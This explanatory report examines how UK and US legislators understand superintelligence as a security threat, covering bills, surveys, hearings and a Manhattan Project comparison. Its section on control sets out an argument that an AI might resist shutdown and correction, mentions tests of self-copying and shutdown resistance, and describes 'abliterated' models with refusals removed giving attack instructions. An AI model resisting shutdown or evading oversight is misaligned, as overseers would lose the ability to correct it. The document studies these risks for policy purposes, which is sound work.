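# Superintelligence as a national security threat: what legislators know and what moves them to act

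## What does it mean to treat superintelligence as a national security threat?

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, from research and programming to planning and persuasion. No one has shown that such a system exists, but several companies are trying to build one. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators argue that governments should treat the prospect as a national security threat comparable to nuclear weapons. Others think the danger is remote or exaggerated, and some fear that the security label would itself cause harm.

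The more modest term "frontier AI" covers the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier this year will probably be behind it next year. The term is also becoming an official status in Washington. According to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, will use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models.

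People usually place artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks, between today's ordinary systems and superintelligence. When OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026).

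On the same day, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, which requires a definition of superintelligence. The summary by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. That low threshold is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and if Brockman was right about Astra, the ban might cover a product that was already out. When Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September, the Los Angeles Times account, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), used only "exceeds", which is a much stricter definition. Both versions also cover any AI system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

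Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, brought a similar bill in the UK, but it defines superintelligence by its danger, without comparing it to human ability. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill covers systems that can seriously damage UK security through their capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The American bill defines superintelligence mostly by ability. A legislator can accept that the ability is coming and still doubt the danger, which is much of what people disagree about.

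### Three claims under one label

When a politician calls AI a national security threat, the claim may be any of three, or a blend.

The misuse claim is that people will use AI to do harm. They can already do this with present systems, without superintelligence. Late in 2026, UK prime minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI tools had enabled a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which had to take some services offline (Associated Press, 2026). The authorities did not yet know who was behind the attack.

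The rival-state claim is that another country will get the most powerful AI first and use the advantage. President Donald Trump made a version of this claim in a December 2025 executive order, writing that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" (Federal Register, 2025). On this view, the technology is welcome and the danger lies in who controls it.

The loss-of-control claim is that AI systems will act against their operators' intentions and that people will be unable to stop or correct them. Researchers loyal to their country could cause this by accident, without any enemy involved.

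The remedy depends on the danger, and some remedies conflict. If the danger is a rival state, the obvious answer is to build faster and keep advanced chips out of the rival's hands. If the danger is loss of control, building faster makes things worse, whoever wins. If the danger is misuse, the remedies are more routine, such as better cyber defences and checks on who may use which model.

Even so, lawmakers often don't separate these claims. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads a campaign through ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean both serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities and formal recognition of superintelligent AI as a threat. The two goals are compatible, but a minister could make the investment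 in the name of national security without formally recognizing the threat.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as framing AI both as a strategic asset and as an emerging attack vector. By that description, the order rests on the rival-state and misuse claims. Someone who heard only that the White House now regarded AI as a security matter could easily misunderstand which threat it had in mind.

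### The argument about control

In its shortest sound form, the loss-of-control argument runs like this:

1. AI companies may well succeed in building superintelligence.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system pursues the goals its makers intend, or how to check that it does.
3. A system that pursued other goals would have reason to resist shutdown and correction, since either would keep it from reaching them.
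4. A system better than the best humans at planning, hacking and persuasion would have a good chance of resisting successfully.

So building superintelligence with present methods carries a serious risk that people lose control of it, perhaps permanently. The argument doesn't establish that this will happen or predict when, and it doesn't assume that the machine would be conscious or hate anyone.

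Experts dispute different steps of this argument. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report disagreement about how likely loss of control is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the field's closest equivalent to an official scientific review. The report describes a slowdown, steady continuation and dramatic acceleration of AI progress as all plausible before 2030. The acceleration would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. Burnham told MPs that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

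The evidence on resistance is partial. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gathers recent tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves, resist shutdown or improve their own supporting software. It classes the results as evidence of component abilities, not evidence that current systems could cause full loss of control. Sceptics can fairly point out that nobody has observed a full loss of control, but the aim is to prevent one from happening. According to Burnham, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, believes but is not certain that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee them.

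Part of the disagreement is also over what "loss of control" means. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that work on the subject often fails to define control, and that people could lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates active loss, where systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, from passive loss, where people hand important decisions to AI because they trust it or because their competitors have done the same. The four steps above concern active loss. Passive loss may well be more likely, but it involves no act of defiance that a security service could detect.

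### How a state ranks its threats

Politicians use phrases like "top-level threat" loosely. States, however, rank threats in ways that an outsider can look up.

A national security strategy is a government's public statement of the dangers it faces and how it plans to respond. The British strategy of 2010 sorted risks into three tiers, with terrorism, cyberattack, a military crisis between states, and major accidents or natural hazards in the highest. A threat assessment is narrower. It is a formal judgement by intelligence agencies of who or what could harm the country, how badly, and how likely that is. In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence publishes one each year, and agency heads answer questions about it before the intelligence committees of Congress. British officials also keep a National Risk Register, which plots risks by likelihood and impact. Loss of control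 over a superintelligence fits awkwardly into a threat assessment, because analysts are used to asking what an adversary can do and what it wants, and in this case there may be no adversary until late in the process.

Spending shows how seriously a government takes a threat more reliably than its wording does. The US government's centre for testing AI gets about $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. That implies AISI gets around $80 million a year, which is tiny compared with any large state's defence spending.

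A threat with its own permanent committee also gets expert staff, regular hearings and members whose careers depend on the subject. AI had no such committee in Congress when Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker of the House, had declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, and that some incoming committee leaders were then lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdiction.

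Military planning is also evidence, because armed forces write plans for the threats they take seriously, assign a command to each and hold exercises. If superintelligence were a top-level threat in the full sense, it would appear in the highest group of the national security strategy and in the annual threat assessment, have its own budget and committee, and feature in military exercises, as well as being mentioned in ministers' speeches.

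*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gives the standard account of how an issue becomes a security issue. It treats security more as something people do with words than as a property of a danger. Somebody makes a "securitising move" by claiming that a thing of value (a state, a people, a way of life) faces a threat to its existence, and that the threat justifies measures outside the normal rules of politics. The move becomes securitisation only when the relevant audience accepts the claim.

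Sobel's speech in the Commons fits the pattern closely. Sobel presented British sovereignty as under threat, described superintelligent AI as a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres", and proposed a ban with criminal penalties. Ministers and other MPs will decide whether this attempt to securitise AI succeeds. The theory leaves open whether the threat is real, since a state can securitise something harmless or treat a grave danger as routine business for a junior minister and a consultation.

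### What a legislator can do

Legislators' mildest power is to ask questions. British MPs can question ministers and call witnesses before select committees. The chairs of those committees question the prime minister together as the Liaison Committee, which is where Burnham spoke. MPs can also raise a subject in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. In a debate there in June 2026, Sobel named AI and data centres as one of two types of national emergency the country must prepare for (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). A minister replies to such debates, but nobody votes. Congressional committees have stronger powers, since they can subpoena testimony and documents.

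The two systems differ more in how they control spending. Congress writes the federal budget and can give an agency funds that the president never asked for. In the UK, only ministers can propose new spending, so a backbencher who wants more money for AISI has to persuade a minister.

Legislators can also place duties on agencies, often by amending a bill that the government already wants. Sobel tried this with *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven other MPs backed it, from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independents. The amendment would let the government give a minister power to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, when a security compromise that AI had helped cause posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to hold regular emergency exercises. Every six months,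 the minister would report to Parliament on possible causes of such an emergency, including hostile use by states and others, autonomous cyberattack, and systems that escape human oversight.

The amendment would create a standing threat assessment and a rehearsal, two signs that the state takes a threat seriously. Its clause mentions systems "described as" superintelligent AI as one item for the reports to cover, but does not define superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* therefore overstates the amendment's effect when it says the amendment defines superintelligence in law, perhaps for the first time anywhere. The Commons had not yet considered the amendment in early June, and by August the bill was in the Lords.

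Finally, a legislator can introduce a bill. Sobel's ban is a private member's bill, meaning it comes from a parliamentarian who is not a minister. Such bills seldom become law because they lack government support and parliamentary time. The ban from Sanders and Casar was also unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans still controlled.

All this makes it worth keeping three things apart:

- **Awareness** means that a legislator knows the claim. The MPs who heard Burnham relay AISI's view were aware of it afterwards, whatever they made of it.
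- **A position** is a public stance. By July 2026 more than 125 UK lawmakers had backed ControlAI's campaign for recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, by Ahmed's count. Support of this kind costs little and binds no one.
- **Action** is the use of formal powers because of the claim. Sobel's bill is an example, even if it goes nowhere.

A legislator's reason for acting matters. A senator who votes for tighter limits on chip exports to hold back China is acting on the rival-state claim, and the vote is not evidence that the senator worries about losing control of superintelligence.

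### "Super intelligence" in Washington

Until the autumn of 2026, a politician who talked about superintelligence almost always meant machines beyond human ability. The word is no longer a reliable sign of that meaning, because on 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order's full text, printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same meaning that US law gives to artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* paraphrases that meaning as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans define, which is broad enough to include a program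 that recommends films.

Trump explained the change by saying that today's systems far exceed what the field's founders had in mind when they named it. The Hindustan Times attributed the change to public relations, citing a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

The order changes no statute. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that only Congress can change the legal definition, though the president's science adviser had until late November to propose a new one. Trump went further than the order. In October he posted that the White House considers people who say "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", and later in the autumn he announced that the financial markets regulator would soon require the term "super intelligence", as The Straits Times reported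 in *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026).

The word has since entered official names, including that of the Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, which Carter (2026) described in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The name does not show that the intelligence agencies have accepted the campaigners' case, though a reader who knows only the older sense of the word might think so. In September Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

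Spelling does not reliably show which meaning a speaker intends either. The Los Angeles Times printed Sanders's warning about "a super intelligence" that could act independently of human control, which has the old meaning even though the term is written as two words. A count of how often the term appears in American hearings or speeches after September 2026 is therefore worth very little unless somebody also reads the passages and checks whether the speaker means machines that surpass people and thinks people could lose control of them.

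## How much did legislators know before the summer of 2026?

Nobody knows what share of MPs or members of Congress had heard by June 2026 that people might lose control of AI, because no known survey asked them. The indirect evidence comes from surveys about AI in general, the public record of what legislators said and signed, and the recollections of people who briefed them. All of it has flaws, but all of it suggests that most legislators associated AI with jobs, deepfakes, cyberattacks and competition with China, and that only a small minority had said anything in public about losing control of it.

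### What the surveys asked

The most detailed questionnaire went to American state legislators in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 legislators and heard back from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Staff could answer on a member's behalf, and Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. Respondents first said how much they had heard about AI "before today", from nothing at all to a lot. When they later chose between pairs of statements, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, and 73% thought AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy to deal with.

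Those majorities are weaker evidence of alarm than they seem, because the respondents were probably thinking of fairly ordinary uses of AI. The questionnaire's examples included spam filters, skin-cancer diagnosis, facial recognition and self-driving cars. It also included a version of the rival-state claim, as a choice between keeping the United States the global leader in AI and making sure that AI respects human rights. On another question, 65% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said the risks of lethal autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits. Nothing in the questionnaire concerned AGI, superintelligence or loss of control.

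The British equivalent is a YouGov survey of 108 MPs between 3 and 31 May 2023, commissioned by Appraise, a network for people who work in AI policy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% of MPs felt optimistic about AI and only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. Only 6% believed that existing regulators had the skills to handle AI, according to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). Thom Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* adds that 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. Superintelligence is not among the subjects Appraise lists for the survey, which are jobs, fairness, the speed of development, the competence of regulators and a range of applications such as online safety.

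MPs rated themselves, so the 23% is an unreliable measure of knowledge. An MP who has read a good deal about AI may be more willing to admit confusion than one who has read nothing. Nearly all the answers also came before leading AI scientists and company heads published their one-sentence warning about extinction, which introduced many politicians to the idea. Fieldwork ended the day after it appeared. A general election then replaced about half the Commons in July 2024.

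In a more recent poll, 40 Ohio state legislators anonymously answered six questions about AI on 2 March 2026. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that most of them used AI in their own work, but 38% were undecided about whether government should use it more. Among Democrats, 73% wanted federal regulation and 7% wanted state regulation. Among Republicans, 28% wanted federal regulation, 40% wanted state regulation and 8% wanted none. These percentages match a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, which would mean that the 7% was one person. Only 3% of the legislators, probably also one person, said that people should avoid AI.

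*Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* had a much larger sample, with a little over 500 officials in each of its 2022 and 2023 waves. It found a mix of concern, optimism and uncertainty. But the respondents ran counties, towns and townships, and had no say over national security.

### What members of Congress had said

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is the closest thing to a full survey of what members of Congress think about AGI. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for every member's public statements on AI, then used GPT-4o to score each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a danger to humanity as a whole, and how far they saw AI as a contest with China. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so the survey is no older than that.

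This method put the number of members who took AGI seriously at "roughly 20". The post names 21, about 4% of Congress. Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from another 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

Going by the quotations in the post, perhaps nine of the 21 had talked about machines that might escape human control or threaten humanity. Representative Don Beyer, one of the nine, argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity was too large to ignore. The post describes seven of the 21 as only or mostly concerned with losing a race to China. It describes the other fourteen as having at least some concern for safety, but this includes concern about misuse. Senator Mike Rounds, for instance, had warned that "bad guys" could use AI to create pandemics.

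Some names are on the list on weak evidence. Representative Eric Burlison is quoted only as saying that AI will probably be one of the most consequential technologies of the century. Representative Dan Crenshaw's entry is based on a podcast he recorded in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that superintelligence would kill everyone. The post's author checked its quotations and some of the scores and found few errors, but still calls the scores noisy. The list can also miss members who have read plenty about AI but never spoken about it in public.

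The post also notes that three of the members strongest on AI safety have technical backgrounds. Bill Foster was a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Beyer was taking a master's in machine learning at 75. The author concludes that people who know the technology fear it. Three people are weak evidence for this, and Beyer may have enrolled because he was already worried.

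Legislators who know about superintelligence also don't quickly take a position on it. Bernie Sanders is on the list, but he didn't propose a ban on superintelligence until September 2026, when Axios called him the first prominent American politician to do so.

A simpler method is to count words. Anyone can search Hansard, the official record of the UK Parliament, by keyword, and the result is easy to check. But a search for "superintelligence" or "AGI" would miss Representative Brad Sherman, who said that he expected to see "new species possessing intelligence which surpasses our own". It would find Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi's remarks at a June 2025 hearing of the House select committee on China, but the count would mislead because he moved within a few sentences from the threat of losing control of AGI to the threat of a rival state using it. He played a clip from *The Matrix*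 and explained that its rogue army was a form of AGI that had broken loose from human control, then said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, which would seek "to surveil and suppress us" (U.S. Congress, 2025).

Questions in hearings reveal more about what members know than word counts do, because a member has to think about the subject to ask one. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda asking at the same hearing whether a loss of control by any state, including America, could produce an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to contend with. Her question is a precise statement of the claim, which doesn't depend on who wins the race.

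Tokuda was responding, however, to a witness who had just raised the subject. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now handles government affairs for the AI Policy Network, had submitted written testimony on two races with China. Beall (2025) describes one as a familiar contest for economic, military and geopolitical advantage, and the other as a race toward superintelligence, which he says gets less attention because it is unprecedented. So the questions that day partly reflected who had chosen the witnesses. Representative Dusty Johnson said he suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", which suggests that much of it was new to them. A commentary on Congress's handling of AI, *Congress Asks Better Questions*, calls real discussion of AGI there "unusual".

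In Britain, Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records a House of Lords written question from October 2025 on whether the government had assessed the risk of superintelligent AI to national security. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answered that there was considerable debate and uncertainty, but that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously". Parallel Parliament also records a December question that received nearly the same answer. Separately, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, read the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy a warning by Stephen Hawking and wondered aloud what it implied for the human race. These exchanges show that some parliamentarians knew of the claim that superintelligence could be a threat, but not how many did.

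Signed statements are flawed in a different way, because they miss legislators who were never asked to sign and the many who heard the argument and declined. A signature does show that a legislator has at least seen the words. ControlAI's own figure from 2025 was one signature for every three lawmakers briefed, so a count of its supporters left out about two-thirds of the lawmakers it had briefed.

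### What the briefers reported

The bluntest claims that legislators know little about superintelligence come from campaigners, who have an interest in the answer. Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, which exists to inform lawmakers about the subject. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* quotes Miotti as saying that most lawmakers "still have not heard about superintelligence and its dangers".

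His colleague Leticia García Martínez gives more detail in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), which covers meetings with UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. She estimates that 80–85% of them were only "somewhat familiar" with AI, largely through occasional use of tools like ChatGPT for basic tasks. Their staff knew slightly more, though one staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian who had just heard about the risks replied that a company's board would stop any system that was too dangerous.

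By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings. In García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she recalls that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users or resist shutdown, and that such behaviour arises in training. She also quotes an American advocate who writes as Mass_Driver and had been meeting congressional offices:

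- In December 2024 at least five offices, some of them with seats on the Judiciary Committee, were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.
- In February 2025 a member of the House did not know that people cannot simply read a large language model's inner workings.
- In April 2025 the director of a district office asked for material to help explain what a data centre is.

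All this evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer, because the less lawmakers know, the stronger the case for funding people to brief them. Nobody tested these legislators, and García Martínez judged their familiarity from conversation. Still, her sample probably makes Parliament look better informed than it is, because it consists mostly of people who agreed to spend 45 minutes on the subject.

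A larger problem is that a campaigner can easily mistake doubt for ignorance. The staffer with the chicken recipes had tried the product and found it unimpressive, which was a reasonable opinion of some chatbots but a poor guide to what later ones would do. An office could also know the argument about control well and still miss a legal detail like whistleblower law. The anecdotes are good evidence that many offices lacked the background to judge the argument, but weaker evidence that those offices had never heard it.

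### April 2026 in the House of Representatives

In April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", which gives a clearer view of what members were thinking about. Anthropic had recently announced Mythos, a model it was withholding from general release because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. AP reported what eight members said.

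| Member | What the member raised | Nearest security claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| James Walkinshaw (Democrat) | Federal workers may be putting sensitive government data into chatbots | None of the three; a data leak |
| William Timmons (Republican) | Whether to outlaw AI pornography that uses a person's likeness | Misuse |
| John McGuire (Republican) | AI might stop US forces from taking lethal action, on moral grounds | Loss of control, in a narrow sense |
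| Yassamin Ansari (Democrat) | The administration's use of AI in the war with Iran; energy use and climate | None |
| Dave Min (Democrat) | Effects on constituents, and a possible "revolution" if Congress fails to prepare | None; social unrest |
| Maxwell Frost (Democrat) | Technology may outpace lawmakers, with disastrous results | Unclear |
| Eric Burlison (Republican) | Praise for AI in factories; how districts can attract AI firms | None |
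| Eli Crane (Republican) | Whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction" | Probably loss of control |

Only Crane asked directly whether AI might destroy the people building it. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he didn't think it was going to kill us, though he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. McGuire's worry counts as loss of control because it involves a weapon refusing an order, but he would presumably want a more obedient model rather than slower AI development. Beall, also a witness, made the rival-state claim, warning that the country could lose its competitive edge. AP also reports that many members worried about Mythos and its apparent ability to hack banks and government agencies, so more of them were concerned about misuse than the table suggests.

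On 22 April, the House Homeland Security Committee hosted a closed-door demonstration, open to all House members, of AI models without their safety guardrails. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), the committee's reprint of Politico's account, describes how researchers from a Department of Homeland Security counterterrorism centre compared ordinary models, which refuse dangerous requests, with "abliterated" ones, whose refusal mechanism someone has disabled. An ordinary model declined to plan an attack on the celebrations of America's 250th anniversary, while an abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

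Representative Andy Ogles said after the session that Congress was "light years behind", and committee members said the session gave them new urgency about regulating AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The next day, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the committee's staff in two separate classified sessions. An aide said these covered the companies' new models, critical infrastructure security, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

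Anthropic returned on 13 May to give members a closed briefing with a live demonstration of Mythos. One attendee told CyberScoop that members of both parties focused on preserving the American lead, especially in computing power, and asked which federal agencies were using the model (*Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*). Ogles, who chairs the cyber subcommittee, could not attend, nor could the senior Democrats on the committee and the subcommittee.

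No member in these accounts asks whether the companies could keep control of their own systems. The classified sessions may have gone further than the aide disclosed, but demonstrations also draw attention to the threats that can be demonstrated. A researcher can let a member of Congress type into a jailbroken chatbot but can't do the same with a superintelligence, so the session that frightened members most was about what terrorists could do with a laptop.

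### Why so few knew more

Senators and their staff lacked time more than they lacked access to experts. The organisers of the AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings in 2023, invited every senator, and their roadmap, published through the U.S. Senate, reports more than 150 expert participants.

Noveck (2025) told a House committee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million messages a year, which works out to about 150,000 per voting member. Committee staffs are roughly 40% smaller than in 1980, and Congress's three research and audit agencies have lost 45% of their in-house expertise since the mid-1970s. The work has also grown harder because a 2024 Supreme Court ruling reduced the deference that courts give to federal agencies, leaving more technical detail to Congress.

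British members have even less help. According to García Martínez, an MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Such an office has to deal with AI alongside bus routes, benefit claims and every other bill before Parliament.

Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and closed in 1995 during Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, committee heads asked for studies, a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators approved them, and the office produced some 750 reports over 23 years. By the end it cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. Since 2019 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has run a science and technology team, which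 has grown from 49 people to more than 100 and which Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls "better than nothing".

Companies and privately funded fellows fill much of the gap. Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer. That is slightly more than the Office of Technology Assessment would cost at today's prices, though much of the money went on subjects other than AI. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, says that staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no further direction.

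Keeping the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) might not have been enough to inform Congress about superintelligence. Germany's parliament kept its equivalent and had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch, but the OTA worked on request, so a committee chair would first have had to think superintelligence worth studying. Britain's Parliament also kept in-house advice. Its Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short, neutral briefings for members of both Houses, and a House of Lords Library paper sets out how future AI systems might evade human control and how uncertain experts are about the likelihood. ControlAI's staff nonetheless met few members who were up to date on AI or its risks. An office of this kind helps members who already have a question, and in 2025 most members of Congress and Parliament had no particular reason to ask one about superintelligence.

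## Why have nuclear weapons ranked higher than AI?

Most members of Congress learned about the atomic bomb from the news that the United States had dropped one. By then, a small group around President Franklin Roosevelt had been pursuing the bomb urgently for more than three years because of a physics calculation and a fear of Germany. The executive acted before most lawmakers understood the bomb, which matters to anyone who hopes lawmakers will come to see superintelligence as they see nuclear weapons.

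### From a letter to a weapon

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called the hope of getting practical energy from atoms "moonshine", and Albert Einstein was nearly as dismissive. The outlook changed at the end of 1938, when the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium nuclei in Berlin. Physicists soon realised that each split released neutrons, which might split more nuclei and set off a chain reaction.

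Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, feared that Germany would turn this into a bomb. In August 1939 he helped Einstein write a letter of warning to Roosevelt, but two months passed before Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, could present it in person. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Energy Department's official history, recounts that Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money, but was convinced over breakfast the next day. In *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (1939), Roosevelt said he had convened a board of the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the Army and Navy. The government first spent money on the research in February 1940, when it provided $6,000 (about $140,000 today) for chain-reaction experiments at Columbia University.

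Einstein's famous letter to Roosevelt produced only a committee and a small grant. Einstein wrote that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable, but he could not say how much uranium a bomb would need, and he thought it might be too heavy for an aircraft. Enrico Fermi, who led the Columbia experiments, thought a bomb was unlikely.

In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated how much pure uranium-235 an explosive chain reaction would need. This rare form makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Neutrons escape through the surface of a lump of it, and a bigger lump has less surface relative to its volume. Above a critical size, the lump produces more neutrons than it loses, and the reaction runs away. *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* put the critical mass at only about 600 grams and predicted an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite, enough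 to destroy the centre of a big city.

Frisch and Peierls's 1940 estimate of the critical mass was more than 70 times too small. The modern value is about 46 kilograms, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. A note added to the memorandum in 1994 attributes much of the error to one input, the likelihood that a neutron splits a nucleus, which they set about three times too high. The critical radius is inversely proportional to that likelihood, and mass grows with the cube of the radius, so this error alone made the estimated mass about 27 times too small.

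The memorandum was still a good way to warn a government. Readers could follow its opening pages without knowing any physics. Frisch and Peierls said which parts of their case rested on established facts, named the critical size as the main uncertainty, and proposed to settle it by separating a small amount of uranium-235. They admitted that they didn't know whether Germany was working on a bomb. They also warned that Britain probably couldn't use such a bomb without killing large numbers of civilians, but argued that the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one.

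The British government set up the MAUD Committee to check the idea. The committee said it had started with "more skepticism than belief", but by July 1941 it had concluded that a bomb containing 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT (MAUD Committee, 1941). It estimated that a plant able to supply three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. To show what such a blast would do, it described the 1917 accident at Halifax, Nova Scotia, where an exploding munitions ship destroyed almost everything within three-quarters of a mile. It also conceded that nobody could test the bomb's main principle on a small scale.

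In Washington, Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, had wanted something this definite. He had asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the uranium work, and its panels reported in May and July 1941 that a bomb was possible, but at an uncertain date and certainly not before 1945. They were right about the date, but Bush found their reports disappointing. The draft from London reached him a few days after the July report.

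On 9 October 1941 Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace, along with estimates of cost and duration, and warned them how uncertain it all was. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research, to come back before starting production, and to leave the financing to the president. A new American review in November confirmed the basic British conclusion, even though it put the critical mass anywhere between 2 and 100 kilograms. By March 1942, with the country at war, Roosevelt wanted "the whole thing" pushed and said that time was of the essence.

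### What Congress knew

At first the War Department paid for the project out of money that Congress had voted for the Army Corps of Engineers and for "expediting production", a vague heading in the military budget. By 1944 the project needed far more. Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall went to see Speaker Sam Rayburn and other House leaders, and a similar meeting with leading senators followed.

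Seven or eight legislators knew that a 1944 spending bill contained $800 million for the bomb, according to New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. One of them, Senator Elmer Thomas, had never heard of fission before his meeting about the project. House Speaker Sam Rayburn had never heard of Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime scientific research. Edmondson searched the floor debates and found no one asking about the money. Her account needs some caution, because the historian Barton Bernstein has accused her of making errors in her original article and presenting long-known facts as discoveries. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024) recounts his criticisms.

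*Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) confirms that Stimson had spoken to the Speaker and congressional leaders about a year earlier, and says that the relevant House subcommittee had heard about the project only "in a general way". In February 1945 Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, was running out of ways to put Congress off. The project employed 120,000 people, so members were hearing rumours of waste from their constituents. The department had already refused to let Senator Harry Truman's investigating committee visit a site in Washington state. Representative Albert Engel, who sat on the subcommittee that funded the Army, was threatening to demand an investigation.

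Patterson met Engel and two colleagues, told them it was the department's most secret and most important project, and said that he himself didn't know what it was. He then advised Stimson to give Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. By then the department had spent $1.2 billion on the project.

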